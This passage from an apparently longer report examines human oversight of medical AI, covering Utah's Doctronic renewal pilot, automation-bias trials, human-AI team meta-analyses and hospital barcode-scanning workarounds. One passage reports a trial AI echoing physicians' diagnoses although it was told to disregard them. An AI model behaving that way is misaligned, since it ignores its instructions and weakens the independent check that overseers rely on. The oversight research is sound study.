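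The state refused the next day. Officials argued in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that the pilot was already safe because a physician reviewed every refill. That is a reasonable defence of the first phase, but it does not apply to the third, in which physicians would not review most renewals.

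The Doctronic agreement ran to October 2026, and any extension required a new decision by the office. In the same month, Utah approved three more pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). The state's wider programme already goes beyond renewals. The company Nolla Health, for example, has permission to use AI to diagnose and treat mild acne.

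### When one fault affects everyone

A *common-mode failure* is one fault that causes many cases, or several layers of protection, to fail together. A thousand physicians make different mistakes, but if one model handles all their renewals, a bad update can introduce the same mistake across their practices at once. An attack that works on one copy of the model may also work on the others. Outside testers found potential weaknesses of this kind in Doctronic's system, although the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy judged that its safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

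Average error rates can hide this risk. Suppose a machine gets 3% of tasks wrong in an ordinary month, compared with 3.5% for a worker with a good check. In one month out of 50, a bad update raises the machine's error rate to 40%. Its error rate over the whole period is then 3.74%, which is worse than the worker's, although a trial in any ordinary month would have shown it to be better.

Supporters can reply that a fault in a central system can be corrected everywhere at once. If engineers find the bad update and reverse it after three days, the average falls to about 3.07%, and the machine again does better. Changing a bad habit among a thousand physicians would take much longer. A complete log, which the Utah agreement requires, can also help the operator find the affected patients. But reversing an update doesn't undo the harm from doses already taken, so central correction is most useful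 when the fault is easy to notice and the damage is slow or reversible.

Several layers can also fail together when they depend on the same information. If the dispensing record omits a hospital's decision to stop a drug, the AI may approve the renewal, and so may a physician who reviews the same record. Adding reviewers would not help much, but a fuller health record might, as might a conversation in which the patient mentions the hospital stay.

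Auditing a sample of cases works well for finding widespread faults. If a service handles 10,000 prescription renewals a month and one in five is wrong, a 5% audit will include about 100 of the errors. Rare dangerous errors are much harder to find. If only 10 of the renewals contain such an error, a 5% audit has about a 40% chance of including at least one of them, and a 10% audit about 65%. Auditors can improve their chances by sampling more heavily from risky drugs and unusual patients.

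Pre-release tests have the same difficulty with rare cases. If physicians find no serious error in 250 renewals, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, at the conventional 95% confidence level. After 1,000 clean renewals, the limit is about 0.3%, which may still be too high for a fatal error. A short trial therefore cannot settle the question for severe harms. This uncertainty doesn't show that the worker is safer, since people can miss rare cases too.

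Releasing an AI system in stages limits how many people an undiscovered fault can affect, if a bad result stops the expansion. The Utah office says a company that misses a benchmark cannot advance. But the system may change after it passes the early stages. A critic quoted by TechTarget warns of "scope creep", in which vendors make significant changes to an accepted system with less scrutiny than it first received. A major update should therefore go through the stages again.

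Replacement also leaves fewer trained people to take over when the machine stops. If physicians handled a third of the requests in Utah's final phase, an outage would roughly triple their work. The pilot has some protection because Doctronic must keep licensed physicians for referrals and pharmacists can provide emergency refills. Most patients renewing a long-term medicine could also wait a day or two if they applied early. A hospital ward that relied on automatic insulin pumps would have far less time, so it would need enough trained nurses on duty to step in immediately. Their wages would reduce the savings from replacement.

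## The case for letting the machine act and a person approve

An organisation that must keep trained people on hand in case its machine stops could also have them approve the machine's work, an arrangement called human review. People often confuse this with a machine check, because both put a person and a machine on the same case and both are called "human in the loop". They differ in whose answer stands when nobody objects. If a nurse ignores a machine that checks her work, the patient still gets ordinary human care, but if a nurse who reviews a machine's work stops paying attention, the patient gets whatever the machine decided, and human review has become replacement without anyone choosing it.

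### Speed, judgement and the rules

Supporters hope to combine the machine's speed with a person's knowledge of the case. AHRQ, an American health research agency, calls this ideal "the best of both worlds". *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026), a law article, describes the clinician in the room as someone who, unlike a distant developer, presumably knows the patient and the hospital. There is also an identifiable person who made the decision if something goes wrong.

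This approach can save a lot of time. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments at an American X-ray facility. Setting up a basic automated experiment there used to take about six hours, and such work typically required three experts. One scientist directing a team of AI agents needed about two hours. The agents wrote the code, ran the instrument and analysed the data, while the scientist set the goals and questioned the results.

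The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization also recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them, according to *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026). The EU's binding text is looser. Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires developers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively (current wording from the European Commission's *Article 14* page). The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The article requires people to confirm each result only for certain biometric identification systems, where at least two people must do so. Under this wording, a hospital might comply by having a supervisor watch a system and intervene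 when necessary, without approving every case.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July. According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act itself and from 2 August 2028 for products that already have their own safety legislation. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Provisional Deal Announced* places AI in medical devices in the later group.

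### Can a busy clinician do it?

Toro-Tobon and colleagues, writing in the BMJ, accept that someone must oversee medical AI but deny that the treating clinician can be the failsafe. Clinicians already work at the limits of their time and attention. Under human review, they must also judge the output of opaque software and work out what it means for each patient. Human review therefore depends on clinicians being able to care for patients and reliably catch the software's errors at the same time. If they can't, requiring it mainly moves responsibility from the developer to the doctor.

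In one example, an endocrinologist examines a lump in a patient's thyroid and judges it to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the AI's assessment could lead to needless and possibly harmful treatment. Rejecting it means documenting the reasons, reassuring the patient and risking a lawsuit if the AI was right. Deferring is easier, even for a confident physician. The physician made a judgement before the AI flagged the lump, so the same pressure to defer applies when AI checks human work.

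*The Current Status and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Bladder Cancer*, a review, also says that clinicians make hundreds of decisions a day and mostly lack the statistical training to understand how the systems work. Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who's really in the loop?*, a viewpoint in The Lancet, that human oversight often shrinks to cursory approval under time pressure.

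These are largely objections to working conditions, which a hospital could improve. Duke Health's *Comment* lists four things a reviewer needs: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene. Article 14 covers knowledge and intervention but does not mention time. Time is also the hardest to provide, because longer reviews slow the process, and speed was part of what made the arrangement attractive.

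### Physicians who receive wrong advice

Qazi and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested whether reviewers catch errors when they have time and training. In the summer of 2025, they gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes each to diagnose six written cases. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically, and they could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional sources. Half saw the model's ordinary recommendations, and the other half saw recommendations with errors that the researchers had deliberately added in three of the six cases.

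The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The physician's top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. Consulting the AI was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted it. If the harm was confined to the three altered cases, scores on those would have dropped by about 28 points on average.

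A sceptic can reply that this is the ordinary effect of bad information. A physician given another patient's blood results would also score lower, and nobody would call that a bias. The trial can't rule this out, because it had no group that received equally bad advice from a human colleague. It also had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. This is a good objection to calling the result automation bias, but it does little to defend human review, since a reviewer's job is to notice when the machine's information is bad.

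Experts can also miss many errors. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%, so experience helped a great deal, but even they misrated more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong. A real product that was wrong 30% of the time would probably lose its users' trust, so these figures are a poor estimate of how often radiologists would miss errors in practice.

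A better test of the sceptic's reply is whether people abandon answers they have already got right. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI was 96% accurate, but made its accuracy fall from 90% on the first ten recordings to 60%, 50% and finally 0% on the following sets of ten. Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before giving their own. The others answered first and could revise their answer after seeing the AI's.

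In the group that answered first, unaided accuracy did not fall significantly over the four blocks. But in the last block their final answers were only 52% accurate, worse than their unaided answers. The AI was wrong about every recording in that block, so every answer they changed to match it went from right to wrong. Bad information alone does not explain the result, because they had judged many of those recordings correctly on their own. Their confidence in their own judgement fell faster than their trust in the AI.

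It was reasonable for the participants to defer to the system at the start, given what the researchers had told them. Their mistake was not noticing that it had become less reliable. Only six of the 48 mentioned the decline without prompting, and 18 did when asked directly about changes in the system. A real fault might be harder to notice than this one, or easier for a physician who has other clues from the patient in the room. The participants also heard isolated recordings in a laboratory, and more than a third had not yet qualified.

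This experiment also applies to machine checks, because the group that answered first did its own work and then received a machine's objections. They acted on false alarms, as the term is used in the formula for remaining errors. Their results suggest that an AI check that deteriorates unnoticed can make the work worse when the worker has no independent way to settle a disagreement.

### Who should answer first

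Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) compared the two orders directly in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. Seventy American physicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour with a version of GPT-4 instructed to collaborate. In one group, the AI gave its diagnoses before the physician answered, which resembles human review. In the other, the physician answered first, and the AI then gave its own view and criticised the physician's, which resembles a machine check. These first answers served as the measure of unaided work.

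Physicians scored 75% without AI, 82% when they saw the AI second and 85% when they saw it first. The difference between the last two could easily be chance, and the trial was too small to detect a gap of less than about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the group that saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher. The AI alone averaged 87%, not significantly different from either group that used it. An earlier trial with the same cases and an ordinary chatbot found no significant gain for physicians. The collaborative design may have helped in the later trial, but its participants were also more used to AI.

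Physicians who saw the AI's output first saved little time, spending an average of 631 seconds on a case, against 688 for the others. A hospital that wanted reviewers to work much faster than this could not assume that they would do as well.

When the AI gave its opinion after the physician, scores for diagnosis and next steps improved in 52 cases and fell in 12. The AI also tended to echo the physician, even though the researchers had told it to disregard the physician's answer. In a sample of 58 cases, its own list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them first, and 3% of the time when it had not. An AI that echoes the person it is checking will miss more of that person's errors, so a designer should have it form its opinion before it sees the person's answer.

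It is less clear whether the person should answer before seeing the AI's recommendation. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that people, including physicians, deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation first, which favours having the person answer first. But in the last block of the heart-sound experiment, people who had answered first did worse than those who had not (52% against 65%). Answering first does not seem to protect people's answers from the influence of an adviser they believe is better than they are.

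### Teams compared with the better member

Single trials can mislead, and hundreds have now tested whether people and AI do better together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. It reports results in Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. A g of 0.5 means the averages differ by half a standard deviation.

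People working with AI did better than people working alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Adding AI to a person usually helped, but an organisation that already knew which was better could on average have improved its results further by using only that one.

The average combines two opposite effects. When the person was better than the AI, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance compared with the AI alone (g = −0.54). In more than 95% of the combinations, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so the result depended on the person knowing when to trust the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging this.

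They illustrate the point with one research team's experiments. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. If the people's and the AI's errors in the hotel task were independent, the people settled about 60% of their disagreements with the AI correctly, whereas always accepting its answer would have settled 69% correctly.

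Combinations showed a loss when people chose between fixed options and a small, statistically uncertain gain when they created something, such as text or images. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

Most of those AI systems are now obsolete, but the pattern has held. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. In the smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two by 0.35. Explanations were now associated with larger gains over people working alone. The automated pipeline may have made mistakes, and its human audits were small, but it is reassuring that the results agree with those from the earlier, almost entirely separate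 set of studies.

An essay in JAMA, reported by Medical Economics, concludes that where AI alone is consistently better than physicians, having physicians oversee it may make care worse. The averages support this for tasks where AI is well established as better. They are less useful to a hospital that doesn't yet know whether AI or physicians do better on its own patients. Comparing each human-AI team with whichever did better alone in the same experiment is also slightly unfair to the team, because the better result is sometimes due to luck.

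The gains over unaided people are encouraging for machine checks, since that comparison is the one that matters to an employer who intends to keep its workers. But most of these experiments gave people an AI's opinion on every case. Few tested a machine that alerts workers only when it finds an error, so the experiments provide little information about alert fatigue or about workers who assume that no alert means no error.

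### Errors that only one side catches

In the three X-ray experiments, where AI did most of the work, Luthra and colleagues kept every message between the scientist and the agents over more than 50 hours and traced who introduced, caught and fixed each error. Between 59% and 68% of corrections involved at least two participants. The scientist caught another participant's error in 18%, 8% and 18% of all corrections in the three experiments. The lead agent did so in 18%, 25% and 22%, and it also caught many of its own errors.

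The agents and the scientist caught different kinds of mistakes. The agents corrected the scientist's slips, such as a wrong data folder and a number that was off by a factor of ten. The scientist noticed results that did not make physical sense. Once, the lead agent had confirmed that the smallest step between measurements was 0.01 mm, but the scientist saw from a plot that the measurements still sat on a 0.05 mm grid. The setting was correct but had no effect because of a fault in the code, which an agent then found and corrected.

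This is more promising for human review than the heart-sound results, perhaps because the scientist had goals for the experiment and examined plots of the results instead of approving a stream of individual answers. Still, the study covers one scientist at one instrument, and the log includes only errors that somebody caught. AI models also did most of the tracing, although people and other models checked samples of it.

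Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, used questions with known answers, so they could count the errors that nobody caught. They collected judgements from 416 online workers on 3,957 questions relevant to overseeing AI, such as whether a model was lying or an agent's plan was unsafe. They chose tasks on which models still made many mistakes. The most common answer among three workers was right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's model Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. But on 12.7% of all the questions, the workers were right and Sonnet was wrong, so someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78%. People's errors also overlapped less with a model's than two models' errors did with each other, so on these tasks a human reviewer could add more than a second AI.

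AI assistance removed much of this advantage. When workers saw Sonnet's top three answers, in random order, their accuracy on the questions Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. A second method, in which Google's Gemini split the task into parts and asked for help with the uncertain ones, produced a similar drop. Overall accuracy barely changed because the workers did better on the questions the model got right. A manager who looked only at overall accuracy would not notice that the reviewers had become much worse at correcting the model's mistakes.

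### Giving people only the uncertain cases

If reviewing every case makes people less attentive and less independent in their judgment, an organisation could let the AI decide the cases where it has high confidence and give people the rest without showing them the AI's answer. Breast screening programmes have tried versions of this.

Suppose an AI handles 1,000 cases. It is confident about 800 of them and gets 2% of those wrong. It is unsure about the other 200 and gets 30% of those wrong. Working alone, it makes 16 + 60 = 76 errors. If people get 20% of the unsure cases wrong, handing those cases to them reduces the total to 16 + 40 = 56.

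Now suppose that people review all 1,000 answers instead. They correct some share *c* of the 76 errors, and they wrongly overturn 2% of the 924 correct answers, which adds about 18 errors:

errors after review = 76 × (1 − *c*) + 18

Review leaves fewer than 56 errors only if people correct more than half of the AI's mistakes. If they corrected about 21%, roughly the share that assisted workers corrected in the study by Shi and colleagues, review would leave 78 errors, two more than the AI makes alone. Professionals working on their own subject should do better than online workers. But assigning cases by confidence leaves professionals with only a fifth of the cases, so they could spend five times as long on each in the same working day.

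The method depends on the AI being less confident when it is wrong. If its confidence were unrelated to its accuracy, the 200 cases would be a random sample containing about 15 of the 76 errors, and even perfect reviewers could correct only those. Reviewers must also be better than the AI on the cases they receive, which becomes less likely as models improve.

In practice, confidence has been a disappointing guide to whether to use the person's answer or the AI's. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and forms of assistance. Even with the best-performing rule for each combination, choosing between the two answers was on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than always using the person or always using the AI, whichever was more accurate overall. Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one about 73% of the time, compared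 with 50% for guessing. Agreement among the human workers was a weaker signal, at 64%. Some combinations did improve accuracy, so the method may suit particular tasks, but an organisation would have to test it on its own cases first.

Dividing the work in other ways has slightly better support. In the 2024 meta-analysis, only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of a task in advance, and the average gain over the better of the two working alone was too uncertain to rely on. In the 2026 update, studies with some division of labour had better results than those without, though the two groups of studies may have differed in other ways too.

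Assigning cases by the AI's confidence means that no person sees the 16 errors in the example that the AI makes with confidence, whereas people would see them if they reviewed everything. Missing these errors may be acceptable if they are mostly harmless, because people can then give careful attention to the difficult cases. But if one of them could kill a patient, a hospital might prefer to have people review every case in which a confident mistake would be dangerous.

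## Barcode scanning in hospitals: errors caught and workarounds

Some hospitals have scanned barcodes before giving medicines for more than twenty years, so researchers have studied this automated check long after it was introduced. They have counted the errors that still reach patients and watched what nurses do when scanning interferes with their work. A barcode scanner is much simpler than an AI, but busy people have to fit both into their work, and most problems with scanning come from the difficulty of doing so.

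### Errors before and after scanning

Poon, Keohane and colleagues (2010), in *Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration*, observed 14,041 doses at an American teaching hospital that was introducing scanners together with an electronic medication record. Nurses made errors other than bad timing in 11.5% of doses on units without the new system and 6.8% on units with it, a relative fall of 41%. The rate of errors that two clinicians judged potentially harmful fell from 3.1% to 1.6%. Mistakes in transcribing orders, which had occurred at a rate of 6.1%, disappeared, presumably because an electronic order reaches the nurse's screen without anyone copying it out.

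The record and the scanners were introduced together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. Other changes at the hospital could also have helped. But a fall this large over thousands of directly observed doses is unlikely to be due to chance. Errors remained in nearly 7% of doses.

A later Dutch study found a smaller fall in errors overall but a much larger fall in potentially harmful ones. Jessurun, Hunfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of automated unit dose dispensing with barcode scanning*, followed nurses on six wards in Rotterdam before and after the hospital introduced bedside scanning and a pharmacy machine that packs each dose in its own barcoded bag. The share of doses with an error fell from 19.5% to 15.8%, and the share with a potentially harmful error fell from 3.0% to 0.3% (from 44 cases to five).

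Scanning alone can hardly explain that second result, because nurses scanned only 55.9% of medicines and 13.6% of patients. If harmful errors were spread evenly over scanned and unscanned doses, stopping every one among the scanned doses would have cut the rate from 3.0% to only about 1.3%. The packing machine is an obvious candidate for the rest of the fall, since it leaves nurses fewer chances to pick up the wrong box. Other changes during the nearly two years between the two rounds of observation may also have contributed, as may chance, since the second round found only five harmful errors.

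All five of those errors involved unscanned doses, which is better evidence for the scanner. If scanning had made no difference, the chance of this would have been about one in 60. The rate for errors of all kinds was 13.0% among scanned doses and 19.5% among unscanned ones.

But that comparison overstates the benefit of scanning. A nurse who forgets a dose doesn't scan it, so a forgotten dose almost always counts as an error in the unscanned group, which contained 30 of the 33 omissions. Without the omissions, the error rates are about 12.7% and 16.0%, a much smaller gap. Nurses may also skip the scan for awkward medicines, such as injections, that are easier to get wrong anyway.

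Most other studies of barcode scanning have found relative reductions of 30–60%, according to Jessurun and colleagues, and two Danish studies that combined it with automated dispensing found larger ones. The findings are less clear when researchers rely on staff reports of errors. *Implementing a New Electronic Health Record System in a University Hospital*, a study from Helsinki, found that staff reported fewer errors in preparing and giving medicines after scanning began, although many units still did not scan. Reports of errors in ordering medicines rose, possibly just because nurses could no longer give a drug without a correct order in the system, which made bad orders harder to overlook.

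British researchers are studying when scanning helps. *Impact of barcode medication administration on patient safety in UK hospital settings* (Mahmoud, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2025) sets out the study plan. *The impact of Barcode Medication Administration on Patient Safety* (Mahmoud, 2025), a progress report from October 2025, lists 13 provisional explanations that the team was still testing. They link circumstances, such as whether nurses believe that scanning protects patients, to rises or falls in errors. Such basic questions remain open even for a technology this old, and AI checks have a far shorter record.

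### Why a fall in errors is not an interception rate

The 41% fall in errors at the American hospital differs from the scanner's interception rate, which covers only errors that a nurse was about to make and corrected because of an alert. A fall in errors also includes mistakes that never arose because the electronic record was clearer than paper, and it would be smaller if nurses became less careful.

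The formula for remaining errors shows how much this matters. Leaving false alarms aside, three different stories all end with errors in 6.8% of doses:

- If nurses were as error-prone as before, at 11.5%, the scanner intercepted 41% of their errors.
- If the electronic record had already reduced their errors to 9%, the scanner intercepted only 24% of what was left.
- If they had relaxed and made errors in 13% of doses, the scanner intercepted 48%.

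The observers counted errors in the doses that nurses gave, so their results fit any of these.

A more direct method is to count how often an alert changed what a nurse did. At four of the hospitals studied by Koppel and colleagues, staff changed the medicine or the patient after 23,828 alerts in one year, or nearly four times for every 1,000 scans. *An Evaluation of the Impact of Barcode Patient and Medication Scanning* (Barakat and Franklin, 2020) reports a similar rate at a British teaching hospital, though from only 243 scanned doses. In the one error the scanner caught, a nurse had picked up antibiotic tablets when the order was for an injection.

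The rate was higher on two Norwegian wards, where nurses packed each patient's medicines into a drawer by hand before the round. Mulac, Mathiesen and colleagues (2021), in *Barcode medication administration technology use in hospital practice*, watched nurses give 884 medicines to 213 patients and found that scanning stopped a wrongly packed drug from reaching 11 of them. The mix-ups included Lescol, which lowers cholesterol, packed instead of Losec, which reduces stomach acid, and a 2 g bag of an antibiotic packed instead of a 1 g bag.

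These catches amount to between 0.4% and roughly 1% of doses, whereas errors at the American hospital fell by 4.7 percentage points. The hospitals differ too much for an exact comparison, but the gap is large. Much of the improvement in the American study probably came from the routine the system imposed on nurses rather than from alerts. The electronic record shows them which doses are due, and scanning makes them handle one patient and one package at a time. An AI that checks finished work in the background would not impose this routine, so its users should not expect that part of the benefit.

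Alert logs also give a rough idea of how often staff heed warnings. *Barcode medication administration system use and safety implications*, a study of a London hospital trust, examined 586 mismatch alerts from one month. Staff changed course after 37% of them, including 82% of alerts for scanning the wrong patient's wristband but only 27% of those for orders that had expired or been stopped by a physician. Many barcode warnings are false, so staff were not always wrong to continue after the other 63%. The high figure for wristbands is still encouraging, and is probably due to how easily a nurse can check by asking the patient's name.

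### Errors that scanning misses

Scanning did little to reduce the most common errors in Rotterdam. After its introduction, 58% of the remaining errors concerned how nurses handled or administered a medicine, such as failing to shake a suspension or running a drip too fast. Doses given too fast rose from 3.4% to 5.1%. Neither barcode contains the drip speed. The software also did not check the number of tablets, so a nurse who gave two instead of one would get no warning. Infusion pumps that take their settings directly from the order are a better remedy for wrong speeds.

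The hospital still had an error rate of 15.8%, but its rate of harmful errors was only 0.3%. Counting all errors would therefore make the new system look much less useful than it was.

An order in the wrong patient's record is more worrying. Lichtner and Dowding point out in *Mindful Workarounds in Bar Code Medication Administration* that if a physician mistakenly enters a prescription there, every barcode will match and the scanner will confirm the error. They quote a nurse from an earlier study who had seen orders for a heart drug for patients who could not possibly need it. She caught these mistakes because she knew her patients. A nurse who trusts the scanner may stop asking whether an order makes sense.

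Hospitals can add to this danger by using the scanner to save labour. In *Facilitators and barriers in using barcode technology to ensure safe medication dispensing*, a 2026 focus group study at a children's hospital, pharmacists said scanning saved time, for example by replacing a second check by a colleague. A scanner is probably better than a tired colleague at comparing two labels, but only a colleague could also point out that the dose looks large for a small child.

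### How a copied wristband defeats the check

A *workaround* is an informal way of getting work done that bypasses a required step of the check. Koppel and colleagues identified 15 of them between 2003 and 2006 by watching nurses, interviewing staff, sitting in on meetings and reading the scanners' logs. Nurses left out steps, did them in the wrong order or added unauthorised steps. The researchers also listed 31 probable causes, including dead batteries, chewed wristbands and patients being in the shower.

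Copying a patient's wristband is one of the most revealing workarounds. A nurse may do it because the patient is asleep with her arm under the blankets, the computer cart is too big for the room, or the scanner's cable doesn't reach the bed. The nurse prints a second copy of the wristband's barcode and attaches it to the cart. At the next round, she scans the medicine and then the copy, and the computer reports a match without her having scanned the patient's wristband. Koppel and his colleagues found such copies on carts, doorjambs, clipboards and supply cupboards, and some nurses wore several patients' barcodes on their sleeves.

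The match now shows only that the medicine belongs to the patient the nurse has in mind. If she then walks to the wrong bed, nothing warns her. The log still records a successful scan, so anyone who calculates coverage from it will count this dose as checked, even though the most important check did not take place.

Another workaround occurs when a dose comes in several packages. Suppose the order is for 200 mg and the nurse has four 50 mg tablets, each in its own wrapper. She should scan all four, but it is quicker to scan one wrapper four times. This makes no difference if the tablets are identical, but if one of the unscanned tablets is a different strength, or a different drug that looks similar, the computer will not detect the error.

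Neither practice is logged as an override, so the override rates of 10.3% for medicines and 4.2% for patient checks leave out some of the most serious losses of coverage. The logged reasons are not very informative either. For 24,620 of the 31,772 medication overrides, the nurse recorded only that the barcode would not scan, not whether the fault was in the label, the scanner or something else. In the London trust, nurses who skipped a scan had to choose a reason from a menu, and over time the most common choice became "barcode unreadable", which was also the first item on the list. A manager who relied on these answers might spend a lot of money on better labels unnecessarily.

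Koppel and his colleagues found barcodes that would not scan because someone had covered them with a label reminding staff to scan. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a 2024 study of children's wards, describes a hospital with more than one system for identifying patients. Staff had to print each child a new wristband on arrival, but the printers often failed. Other people borrowed the laptops that nurses needed for scanning, and drips of liquid medicine made the labels illegible.

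### Busy wards scan less

For *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration* (2018), the Dutch researchers van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues observed 5,793 doses in four hospitals and found workarounds in about two thirds of them. The odds of an error (doses with an error divided by doses without one) were about three times as high for doses with a workaround.

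This association is strong, but it doesn't prove that the workarounds caused the errors. Omitted doses made up 78% of the errors, and not scanning at all was the most common kind of workaround. A nurse who forgets a dose also fails to scan it, so the same lapse may have been counted as both a workaround and an error, as in Rotterdam. Being rushed might also cause a nurse both to skip the scan and to make a mistake.

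Nurses seem to use workarounds much more often when they are in a hurry. Van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues (2020), in *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals*, used the same observations to look for causes. Workarounds occurred in 45% of doses when each nurse had five patients or fewer, and in 85% when each had six or more. The figure was 54% in the morning round and 94% in the evening round. Both differences remained after adjustment for other factors, although the one between morning and evening shrank considerably. The nurses' experience made no measurable difference.

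The effect of workload may be smaller than it looks. The four hospitals averaged four, five, six and seven patients per nurse, and each used different software, so some of the gap between busy and quiet wards could come from differences in software quality. The researchers allowed for differences between wards and between nurses, but with only four hospitals they could not completely separate the effect of workload from that of software.

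Other evidence supports the link between busy work and skipped scans. In the London trust, scanning was rarest on the busiest of five wards, an acute medical unit. Over 16 months, its nurses scanned 5.6% of some 246,000 doses, while those on a ward for planned urology patients scanned 67%. At 5.6% coverage, even a perfect scanner would catch only about one error in 18. The most common reason nurses on the acute ward gave for skipping a scan was that no scanner was available.

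Scanning in the trust also declined over time. On the acute ward, it fell from about 25% of medicines at first to about 5%, and on two urology wards from over 50% to about half that level. The pandemic contributed, since it was hard to take scanners into isolation rooms. But a trial of only the first few months would have made the system look much better than it did later, and a short trial of an AI tool could easily mislead in the same way if staff try the tool with enthusiasm and then neglect it.

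Nurses were most likely to scan tablets and capsules, which are easy to scan, and least likely to scan items such as inhalers and ointments. The London researchers worry that wards that rely on injections and liquid medicines, such as intensive care and children's wards, may therefore be less protected. If errors on those wards do more harm, the average scanning rate overstates how much harm scanning prevents.

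### Rule-breaking or repair?

A hospital manager could conclude from these figures that nurses are breaking the rules, and some evidence supports this. Observers in London saw nurses dismiss the scanning prompt without trying to scan. The Norwegian nurses scanned 71% of medicines and 80% of wristbands, but some admitted they were scanning only because someone was watching. Since they could scan when observed, the equipment can't have been the whole problem. The five harmful errors in Rotterdam show what may happen when nurses skip scanning.

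The other view is that workarounds make up for a badly fitted system. In Norway, 22% of medicines had no barcode, and nurses scanned 91% of those that had one. The scanner was attached to a laptop on a bulky cart, so some nurses left the cart in the corridor and treated the patient without scanning the wristband. The drawers were too small for inhalers and infusion bags, so nurses had to walk back and forth to a distant medicine room. Koppel and colleagues found no malice behind any of the 15 workarounds, and they traced many of them to the design of the system. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a 2025 review of interview and observation studies, likewise found that the studies reported materials, system design and the work environment only as obstacles.

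The Dutch results suggest that carelessness and ignorance are not the main cause, because new and experienced nurses behaved similarly and the number of patients made a difference. Nurses also reasonably complain about the time scanning takes, although the research is mixed. Grailey and colleagues cite one study in which scanning made medicine rounds longer and another in which the time spent giving medicines did not change.

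Some workarounds protect the patient. Koppel and colleagues mention nurses who skip the scan because a drug is needed urgently or because they would have to wake the patient to reach the wristband. In London, staff sometimes gave a medicine in a different form from the one prescribed so that the patient would not miss a dose. Most studies of errors have no way to record the benefit of such decisions. Jessurun and colleagues, for example, counted a departure from the order as an error, so a nurse who sensibly gave a liquid instead of a tablet would have made the ward look less safe.

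Lichtner and Dowding offer a test for telling harmless workarounds from dangerous ones. The scanner prevents errors only if four things happen before the dose. The nurse confirms that the barcode belongs to the patient, for example by asking for a name and date of birth. She then scans it to open the patient's record, scans the medicine against that record, and finishes with one patient before starting on the next. A workaround that keeps all four steps still provides the scanner's protection, even if it breaks a rule.

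Scanning a copy of a patient's wristband breaks the rules, but it doesn't always defeat the purpose of the scan. A nurse can still confirm the patient's identity if she brings the copy to the bedside and checks it against the patient's name and date of birth. She skips that check if she scans the copy in the corridor and relies on memory, but the log looks the same in both cases.

On balance, the idea of repair better explains why workarounds occur, particularly the effects of workload and equipment. But an understandable workaround can still leave a patient unprotected. Even if a hospital accepts the nurses' reasons, it has to remove the cause, or nurses will continue to keep copied barcodes on the carts.

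How far this applies to AI depends on how the check gets its information. Software that automatically reads each order as a physician writes it doesn't rely on a charged scanner or a step that staff can skip, so it could check nearly every order. Staff would probably neglect a tool that they had to open or type details into, as they did the scanner. They might also learn which answers dismiss its warnings, much as nurses learned to pick the first reason on the menu.

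### What raised scanning rates

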